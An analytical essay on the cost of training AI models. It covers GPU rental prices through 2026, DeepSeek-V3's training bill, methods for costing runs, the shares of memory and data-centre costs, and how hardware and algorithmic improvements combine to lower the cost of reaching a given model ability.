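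List prices are a poor guide to what most customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The $2.74 figure cannot be compared directly with the one-year contract prices because it comes from a different index. Still, prices rose at several companies, so the rise in early 2026 is unlikely to have been a quirk of one survey.

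Many people in the industry had instead expected the rent for older chips to fall as Blackwell chips, which compute more cheaply, became available. It would have fallen if customers could get as many of the new chips as they wanted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new chip does twice the work of an old one and rents for $3 an hour. Nobody who could get a new chip would pay more than $1.50 an hour for an old one. But if the new chips are fully booked, customers have to bid for the old ones, and the rent can rise to whatever the work is worth to them.

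By March 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. SemiAnalysis attributes the demand to AI agents, image and video generation, and the wider use of open models. The memory shortage also limited supply. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled projects that no longer looked profitable. More expensive memory therefore raised the price of computing even for customers who rented chips built years earlier.

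New chips were still better value during the shortage. A B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $3.68 an hour in April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' index, while an H100 rented for $2.80 in March. The B200 has 2.2 times the peak 16-bit speed, so each operation cost about 40% less. Technical progress had continued, but the owners of the chips kept more of the benefit. A year's rent on an H100 comes to about $15,000 at $1.70 an hour and about $20,600 at $2.35, while the chip cost its owner the same amount either way.

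How much higher rents affect a developer depends on how it gets its chips. Google trains on chips it buys at close to cost. Large AI developers mostly sign contracts for four or five years, so those that signed before the shortage still pay the old rates, while smaller developers on short contracts pay the new ones. SemiAnalysis expected rents to keep rising. It benefits from interest in this market because it earns money from rental data and helps developers find chips, but later prices have so far supported its forecast.

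Newer chips have since become more expensive to rent as well. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a report from 4 December 2026, gives figures from the data company Silicon Data. Between May and November, the price of renting Nvidia's B200 rose 28% on the spot market, where customers rent without a long commitment. It rose 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts. The smaller rise for longer contracts suggests that cloud companies and their customers expect part of the increase to be temporary.

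## What does a training run cost, and how much of it would cheaper hardware remove?

If computing hardware became ten times cheaper and every other cost stayed the same, developing a new language model would cost roughly half as much, because staff make up much of the cost. The saving would be much closer to tenfold for repeating a run that somebody else has already worked out, since nearly all of that cost is computing time. The largest runs have become more expensive despite falling hardware prices, because developers keep making them bigger.

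### From FLOP to dollars

The computing bill for a run follows from two short formulas:

chip-hours = FLOP needed / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is in operations per second, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For a language model, the FLOP needed is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. For each parameter, processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

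Few leading developers publish enough to fill in these formulas, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which reduces the computation. The main stage of training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so it required 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek ran this on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The main stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, or just under two months. Each chip therefore averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 35% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so utilisation was between 17% and 35%.

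Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million.

The hours are easier to predict than the dollars. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that DeepSeek-V3 needed 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10% of the real number. But its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, because it assumes that a chip-hour costs about $1.16. The next table reprices DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours, supposing that an H800 rents for the same as an H100:

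| Price per chip-hour | Basis | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| $1.16 | *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* | $3.2 million |
| $1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 | $4.7 million |
| $2.00 | DeepSeek's assumption | $5.6 million |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | $6.6 million |
| $2.74 | Index of transactions, October 2026 | $7.6 million |
| $5.97 | Amazon's list price for reserved chips, October 2026 | $16.6 million |

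The same computation costs five times as much in the last row as in the first. A tenfold fall from DeepSeek's $2 per GPU-hour would cut the cost to about $560,000, provided the new chips ran at the same utilisation.

DeepSeek's report states that its total excludes earlier research and test runs. The total also excludes salaries and data, since it is chip-hours multiplied by a rental rate. A newcomer could not have bought the machines for $5.6 million. An H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, so 2,048 chips at that price would cost $61 million, and servers and networking would roughly double that.

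### Three ways to cost a model

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues tried to fill in the missing items. They compared three methods, using models released by the end of 2023.

Their preferred method charges a run for the value that its hardware loses while the run lasts, and adds the electricity. It assumes that hardware loses value as fast as new chips improve, and for this it uses Epoch AI's trend of a tenfold gain in about seven years. The formula is:

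hardware cost = value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss that corresponds to the seven-year trend. The value per chip includes a share of the server and the network. Cottier and colleagues' usual allowances for these raise the value of a $30,000 H100 to about $60,500, so the formula gives $2.23 an hour before electricity. That is close to the rent DeepSeek assumed.

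Under this method, faster progress in hardware makes a run on existing chips slightly more expensive, because the chips lose value sooner. When Cottier and colleagues shortened the assumed time for a tenfold gain from 7.1 years to 5.6, their cost estimates rose by 10% on average.

The second method multiplies chip-hours by the rent that cloud companies charge. Its results are about twice as high as the first method's on average, and they probably overstate the costs of large developers, which own their chips or negotiate private deals. Buying all the hardware costs far more than either estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million in lost hardware value and electricity, and $800 million to buy the hardware.

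Any single estimate could be badly wrong. Meta's engineers recorded that training OPT-175B took 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. For the same run, the rental method gives $1.5 million and the preferred method gives $0.7 million. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues put the 90% range for the preferred method at 0.3 to 4 times the estimate.

The third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts and research staff. Cottier and colleagues think that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run, with a median of 2.2. By that rule, DeepSeek would have spent between $7 million and $22 million on computing for V3. Cottier and colleagues applied the third method to only four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra) because it requires estimating how many people worked on each and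 what they earned.

| Item | Share of final run (hardware and electricity only) | Share of whole development |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% | roughly 23–29% |
| Other server components | 29% | 15–22% |
| Network between servers | 17% | 9–13% |
| Electricity | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research staff | not counted | 29–49% |

The range for chips in the last column is the hardware total, 47–64%, minus the shares for servers and the network. The seven-year trend describes the price of AI chips, which by this estimate make up only about a quarter of the cost of developing a model.

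The staff figures include company shares, which are hard to value. Without the shares, staff account for 19–33% of the cost. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because Google pays less for its own chips and partly because its paper lists 941 contributors, most of whom probably did little work on it. None of the three methods includes the cost of data-centre buildings or of buying training data.

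### Newer breakdowns

These figures predate both the Blackwell chips and the rise in memory prices. More recent company accounts suggest that the balance between computing and other costs has not changed much. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of three developers, Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The table leaves out the cost of running finished models for customers:

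| Company and period | Computing for research and training | Staff and other costs | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion | 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $134 million | 51% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $120 million | 60% |

All three shares fall within Cottier and colleagues' range for hardware, but the comparison is inexact because "other costs" include expenses unrelated to developing a model, such as marketing. The Anthropic figures also come from press reports, whereas the Chinese companies published theirs when they listed on the stock market.

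The best recent breakdown of computing costs is Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which covers a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment. It puts the up-front cost at $38 billion and operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. With the up-front cost spread over the life of the buildings and machines, the centre costs $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60%. Epoch AI assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which works out at about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. The price of a run therefore depends much more on the price of servers than on the price of electricity, although a developer still needs enough power to train at all.

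The yearly cost would be $13 billion if the owner had to replace the servers after three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. For training the largest models, a lifespan closer to three years than seven may be more realistic. Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, though owners can use older chips for other work.

### How far a cheaper part lowers the total

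Suppose that a share *s* of a bill becomes ten times cheaper and the rest stays the same. The new bill is (1 − *s*) + *s*/10 of the old one, so the total falls by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/10)

Servers are 60% of the cost of a data centre. If they became ten times cheaper, the total would fall by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or 2.2. Even free servers would cut it only 2.5-fold, because the other 40% would remain. Hardware is 47–64% of the full cost of developing a model, so making it ten times cheaper would cut that cost 1.7- to 2.4-fold. If only the AI chips became that much cheaper, the cost would fall 1.3- or 1.4-fold.

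The assumption that the rest stays the same is too pessimistic for data centres, because newer chips also do more computation per watt. A run of a given size therefore takes up less of the building and uses less electricity. Epoch AI reports that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year and that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures conflict, since doubling every 2.7 years means a gain of only 29% a year. The lower figure fits better with Epoch AI's example of a threefold gain between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its B200 of 2024.

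If computation per watt grows by 29% a year, a data centre with a fixed power supply can do six times as much computation after seven years. If server costs per FLOP fall tenfold over that period and all other costs per FLOP fall sixfold, the total cost per FLOP falls by a factor of about eight. For someone repeating a fixed training run, the rule that costs fall tenfold in seven years is then only slightly too optimistic about the costs beyond the chips.

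Researchers' salaries don't fall with hardware prices. If every cost except staff fell tenfold, developing a model would become only 1.8 to 2.8 times cheaper, on Cottier and colleagues' figures. Staff costs have grown along with computing costs. OpenAI listed 25 contributors for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, and the staff share of the cost hardly changed. But much of the staff cost goes on working out how to train the model. A team that follows a published method can avoid a good deal of that work, so the cost of reproducing old models falls faster than the cost of developing new ones.

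### Memory's share of the bill

The extrapolation from memory prices holds only if memory is a large part of the cost, and until recently it was a small part. According to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year*, SemiAnalysis estimates that memory took about 8% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2023 and 2024 and will take about 30% in 2026. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (August 2026) gives higher figures of 47% for 2026 and 68% for 2027.

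| Estimate | Memory's share of capital spending | Fall in total if memory became ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, 2023 and 2024 | 8% | 1.1-fold |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | 30% | 1.4-fold |
| TrendForce, 2026 | 47% | 1.7-fold |
| TrendForce, 2027 | 68% | 2.6-fold |

A tenfold fall in the price of all DRAM and flash would cut the cloud companies' spending by less than half, even on TrendForce's estimate for 2026. Most of that price fall would only reverse the rise since the summer of 2025.

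TrendForce's forecast that memory will take 68% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2027 is probably too high. TrendForce expects their total capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. Combined with its memory estimates, this implies that the companies will spend 9% less in 2027 on everything except memory, even though they want more AI chips than they can get. Buyers may also find ways to use less memory. TrendForce thinks cloud companies may put less memory in each system and future AI chips may carry less HBM, according to 龙玥's article *“AI存储税”！Trendforce称：2027年，存储将占主要云厂资本开支的68%* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

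Capital spending covers all of a cloud company's servers, many of which never train a model. A training run depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. One reason is that newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the older H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

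Component costs are a small part of what buyers pay. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a B200 at $2,900 and Nvidia's gross margin on the chip at about 80%. That margin implies a selling price of around $32,000, of which HBM is 9%. If HBM became ten times cheaper, the B200 would cost 41% less to make, but its price would fall by only 8% if Nvidia passed on exactly what it saved. The price would fall by the full 41% only if Nvidia kept the same percentage margin, which it has little reason to do while customers are competing for chips.

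Chips are about 44% of the hardware and electricity cost of a final training run, so HBM, at 9% of the chip's price, is about 4% of that cost. This estimate is rough because it combines Cottier and colleagues' averages with a newer chip. It also relies on Epoch AI's HBM price of $14 to $17 per gigabyte, which is well below the prices now expected for 2027. In August, TrendForce forecast that HBM contract prices would rise another 70% to 140% in 2027, less than the several-fold increase it has also forecast. A 70% to 140% rise would add $2,000 to $4,100 to the cost of making a B200, or 6% to 13% of its price.

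Storage is also a tiny share of the cost of a whole data centre. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a breakdown by the research firm Bernstein that puts storage at 1% to 1.5% of the total, though the breakdown apparently predates most of the price rise.

### Why the largest runs cost more each year

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most computation-heavy models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The rental method gave almost the same rate, 2.5-fold. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a training run will cost a billion dollars around the start of 2027. Epoch AI's more recent rate of 3.5-fold a year comes from a dashboard that focuses on language models, whereas Cottier and colleagues also include image generators and game-playing systems.

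The highest known costs have grown more slowly than either rate. Poleg uses Epoch AI's estimates in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* to show that the record rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026. That is a doubling each year, and it would put the most expensive run at about $400 million. The largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the H100 rents of October 2025 and 40% utilisation, the formula at the start of this section gives a similar cost for that run, about $600 million. Developers have become more secretive, though, and a record based on public information misses any larger undisclosed run.

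Epoch AI attributes the fivefold yearly growth in computation to better chips, longer runs and more chips per run. The speed of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and Cottier and colleagues cite 1.2-fold yearly growth in the length of runs. If utilisation stayed the same, the number of chips in a run must have grown about 2.6-fold a year (5 ÷ (1.6 × 1.2)). Most of the growth in computation has therefore come from using more hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a longer period, and describes machines that have more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars.

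Developers can continue like this only while their budgets grow. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) noted that leading developers were planning deployments costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits. It still concluded from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance was unlikely to stop the growth soon. But no budget can grow fourfold a year for seven years, because it would end up about 16,000 times as large.

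### Does cheaper computing lead to larger runs?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same paradox in AI, where the cost of computing is falling but use is growing so fast that total spending keeps rising.

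Whether a lower price raises total spending depends on how much more people buy. In the simplest model, the amount they buy is proportional to price^(−*e*), where *e* is the elasticity of demand. Spending is price times amount, so it is proportional to price^(1 − *e*). If *e* is 0.5, a tenfold fall in price cuts spending to about a third. If *e* is 1, spending stays the same, and if *e* is 1.5, it roughly triples.

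Falling prices alone could explain the growth of the largest runs only if the elasticity were about 4, because computation has grown fivefold a year while each dollar bought only 1.49 times as much. That is implausibly high. The timing doesn't fit either, because the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips grew faster when prices were flat. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the performance that a dollar bought hardly improved, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, even though Blackwell chips made computing much cheaper during that period.

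The comparison is imperfect because most of those chips also run finished models for customers, and because shortages of packaging and memory limited sales after 2023. Still, it suggests that developers bought more computing mainly because ChatGPT had shown that people would pay for better models, and because larger training runs reliably produced them. Anthropic's spending also kept growing while chips became more expensive to rent, which is consistent with this explanation.

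Cheaper hardware makes training runs larger when the budget is fixed. A university group with a $1 million computing grant will probably spend all of it, whatever chips cost. If the price of computing falls tenfold, the group can train a model with ten times as much computation and still spend $1 million.

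## How much do better training methods add to the fall?

For a model of fixed ability, better training methods have cut costs more than cheaper hardware has. Training a model to match GPT-2 cost about 590 times less in January 2026 than in 2019, and cheaper hardware accounts for only a 6- to 16-fold fall. Large models are harder to compare, but the cost of a given ability probably falls tenfold every one and a half to three years.

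### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours. In the note that Willison reproduced, Karpathy prices each device at $8 an hour, so the run cost about $43,000. His own nanochat run took 3.04 hours on one server with eight H100s. At about $24 an hour for the server, that comes to $73, so the cost fell 2.5-fold a year between the two runs.

The two models are considered equally capable because they have similar scores on CORE, an average of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and Karpathy's model scored 0.2585. A copy of the project's record table on the documentation site Mintlify lists two faster runs from the following week. The second took 2.76 hours, so it cost about $66. According to the same page, CORE scores are noisy. All three records beat GPT-2 by less than 2%, so noise could determine whether a run that saves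 a few minutes counts as a record, but it could not explain a 590-fold fall in cost.

Spot prices, which cloud companies charge for capacity they can withdraw at short notice, would cut the cost to about $20. The fall since 2019 would then be more than 2,000-fold, but this compares a discount price in 2026 with a list price in 2019.

### Hardware's share of the saving

One way to find hardware's share is to assume that computing power per dollar grew at a constant yearly rate over the whole period. At 37% a year, slightly slower than the seven-year rule, a dollar would buy 9 times as much computing power after seven years. At the 49% that Epoch AI found for recent chips, it would buy 16 times as much. Dividing 590 by these figures leaves a 36- to 65-fold saving from better methods, better data and higher utilisation.

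This probably overstates hardware's contribution. The 49% rate includes the switch to Blackwell chips, and prices may not have fallen as fast before 2023. Karpathy used H100s, which went on sale in 2022, so his run didn't benefit from newer chips.

A TPU v3 device had a peak speed of about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and cost $8 an hour, while an H100 reaches 9.9 × 10¹⁴ and cost Karpathy $3 an hour. A dollar therefore bought 6.3 times as much peak computation in the 2026 run as in the earlier one, which leaves a 94-fold saving from everything else. On Blackwell B200s at the April 2026 rent, the 2026 run would have cost about $41 at the same utilisation, and cheaper hardware would have accounted for an 11-fold saving.

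The 94-fold saving comes from higher utilisation and fewer FLOP. The nanochat log records 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, half of what the chips could have done at peak speed in that time. OpenAI never published the equivalent figure for GPT-2, but a common estimate is that the 1.5-billion-parameter model processed 100 billion tokens in training, which takes about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, 2026 | Improvement |
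|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak speed | $5.29 | $0.84 | 6.3-fold |
| Utilisation | 11% | 50% | 4.5-fold |
| FLOP in the run | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21-fold |
| Cost of the run | $43,000 | $73 | 590-fold |

The token estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If GPT-2 processed three times as many tokens as estimated, the FLOP saving was 62-fold, or 1.8-fold a year, and utilisation barely improved. If it processed a third as many, the saving was only sevenfold, or 1.3-fold a year. The central figure is 1.5-fold a year.

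Forecasters should treat the two parts differently. Utilisation can at most double from 50%, so another 4.5-fold gain is impossible, but researchers can keep reducing the FLOP a run needs for as long as they find better methods.

### What changed in the training

The public logs of speed contests show where some of these savings came from. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a model with about 124 million parameters on eight H100s until it predicts text with a set accuracy. The text and the size of the model are nearly fixed, so the records show the effect of other changes. The largest gains came from the architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the network. Contestants also improved the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters. Almost all the time saved came from needing fewer FLOP, and only about 10% came from making the software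 run faster.

Karpathy's contest lets entrants choose the size of the model and the training data. His second record, 4.3% faster than the first, used 8-bit numbers in nearly all layers, which made each training step slightly less accurate but much quicker. He also used a network with 26 layers instead of 24 and trained it on less text per parameter. For the third record, he doubled each batch of text to a million tokens. The old batch size suited a network with only 12 layers, and changing it saved another 5.2%. If each improvement saves about 5%, a tenfold saving takes 45 of them.

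Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Better optimisers and normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing between layers within a stable range, saved the most. Changing the schedule for shrinking the updates during training made almost no difference.

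The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, the individual results implied that a modern model would need 21.7 times less computation than the older kind of network used as a baseline, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. Combining the gains from separate papers can therefore overstate total progress.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

GPT-2 is a single case, so researchers have also estimated algorithmic efficiency from hundreds of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by the researcher Anson Ho, reviews these studies:

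| Study | Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 200 |

The simplest way to measure the gain from better training methods is to pick a level of ability and see how much less computation later models needed to reach it. Few models have both a published score and a known FLOP count, so a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the computation. That gap has more to do with differences between the two companies than with a month of progress, since a fivefold saving every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold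 a year.

The main method of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, has three steps. They first combined results from 38 tests to give each of 179 models a single ability score. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, models of different sizes share the same methods and data, so differences in ability should come from computation. They fitted the equation

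*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is ability, *F* is training FLOP and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Finally, they used this *k* to calculate *b* for the leading models, and found that it rose 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from computation alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as many FLOP.

The result depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only four models in each family. The first two Llama families give savings of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

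Statistical models have another weakness, which Parker Whitfill pointed out in Epoch AI's 2024 study. The study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. In reality methods differ, and the developers with the most computation may also have some of the better methods. Epoch AI accepts that this could make its estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Threefold a year is the most common estimate, but the evidence for it is not strong.

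### Gains that grow with the size of the run

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues find that this assumption is false for the two improvements that mattered most.

One improvement was replacing LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, with transformers, which compare all the tokens in a passage directly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the size of a notable training run in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM would need 352 times as much computation as even an early transformer.

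The other improvement was a better way to divide additional computation between parameters and training text. From 2020, many developers followed a rule that put too much of it into parameters. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow in equal proportion. For a run of the same size, this reduced the computation needed by another factor of 3.7.

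The remaining improvements reduced the compute needed for training 2.6-fold, bringing the total reduction between 2012 and 2023 to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold reduction over the same period. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total reduction may have been just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

The large totals are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which used models with no more than 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, at least 10,000 times less than the runs in question. But the two improvements still accounted for most of the progress when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the estimated difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers by 25%.

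Neither improvement can happen again. Leading language models are already transformers, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the 2022 change as the correction of a single mistake. Anyone forecasting the cost of reproducing a 2026 model should therefore estimate how much methods will improve on those of 2026, not those of 2012.

The measured gain from better training methods can depend entirely on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, only because developers train them in ever larger runs. They stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly improvement over that baseline is zero.

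Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this problem barely affects AI companies' own measurements. He guesses that they compare new methods with those from a few months earlier, when training runs were not much smaller. These measurements would be ideal for forecasting training costs, but companies don't publish them, and he asks them to start.

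### Is the progress mostly better data?

GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The public recreation of that collection has about 9 billion tokens. By 2025 researchers could download far larger collections taken from the whole web, some of them filtered by a model trained to pick out the pages that most improve test scores.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested how much this helped. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on many combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer text reduced the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, while newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Using both reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is much less than 12 × 3.7 = 44, so here too the gains overlapped.

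At 1.57-fold a year, better training methods would reduce the compute needed 24-fold over seven years. That is close to the estimated 21-fold fall in FLOP for GPT-2, a run of similar size.

Gundlach and colleagues give data a smaller role. They did not test it themselves but cite a study in which the efficiency of most older web collections differed by no more than a factor of three. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice and in ordinary English. On these, a 2020 collection called the Pile did worse than the Reddit-based pages, probably because much of it is computer code, patents and scientific papers. A programming test might have reversed the ranking. Some of the apparent progress in data therefore comes from text that matches the test more closely, and this also applies to GPT-2 and CORE.

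Careful selection of training text may also help large models less. A small model has little room for useless facts, but a large one can absorb much more text. Strict filtering leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat the same pages many times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han give this as a reason their result may not hold for leading models.

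Epoch AI nevertheless thinks data must be a large part of the explanation. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs look too similar to account for a gain that large.

If most of the savings come from data, the price of a training run leaves out more of the real cost. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Another method, distillation, trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% of the computation, but somebody first had to pay to train the larger model. Karpathy could match GPT-2 for $73 partly because other people had already collected and filtered the text and published it for free.

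### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is rare evidence about large models. According to backslashN, this limit includes post-training. At April 2026 H100 rents and 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $168 million, so most of these models would cost less than that to train.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, attributed many recent gains to better algorithms instead of more computation. He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude needed.

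The statement is evidence that training methods are improving rapidly, but it does not give a rate. Willison (2025) quotes a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who wrote that Anthropic had already told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Later models are much better and mostly still below 10²⁶ FLOP, but they could have used several times as much computation as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and stayed under that limit.

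If McCandlish is right about outsiders, published estimates of algorithmic efficiency may be too low. Suppose analysts had the correct FLOP count for a model from 2023 but overestimated a 2026 model's count by a factor of three. If they measured a saving of 3-fold a year, the true saving would be 4.3-fold a year. The correction would be smaller if they had overestimated the older model's count too.

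Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, but it has also asked regulators to lower their threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company that only wanted to advertise its efficiency would have little reason to ask for that.

Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The improvement must have come after pre-training, mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successful attempts.

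Most studies of algorithmic efficiency miss the gains from post-training because developers publish little about it. Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI review, which allows for these gains, is a 10-fold saving each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. But reinforcement learning also takes computation, so two models with the same pre-training cost can have quite different total costs.

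### Tenfold times for the same ability

Hardware and methods multiply. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year and a given ability needs a third as much, the cost falls by a factor of 1.49 × 3, or 4.5 a year. That is tenfold in about one and a half years. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates:

| Estimate of the saving from methods and data | Per year | Tenfold time, hardware at 49% a year | Tenfold time, hardware at the seven-year pace |
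|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 2.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 2.0 years | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | 10-fold | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |

The estimated time to a tenfold drop changes by about two years depending on the rate assumed for better methods, but by less than four months depending on the rate assumed for hardware. Even if hardware stopped getting cheaper, methods that cut the cost of training 3-fold a year would reduce it tenfold in 2.1 years.

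The rate for small models might not apply to large ones. The best check is to compare what different developers paid for similar ability:

| Model matched | Original cost | Later cost | Time between | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $43,000 | $73 (nanochat) | 7 years | 2.5 years |
| GPT-3 | $4.6 million | a tenth of that (Mosaic) | 2 years | 2 years |
| GPT-4 | $40 million | $5.6 million (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.75 years | 2 years |

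DeepSeek-V3 matches or beats the original GPT-4 on common tests. Training it took thousands of times as much computation as training GPT-2, yet the cost of matching GPT-4 appears to have fallen at least as fast as the cost of matching GPT-2.

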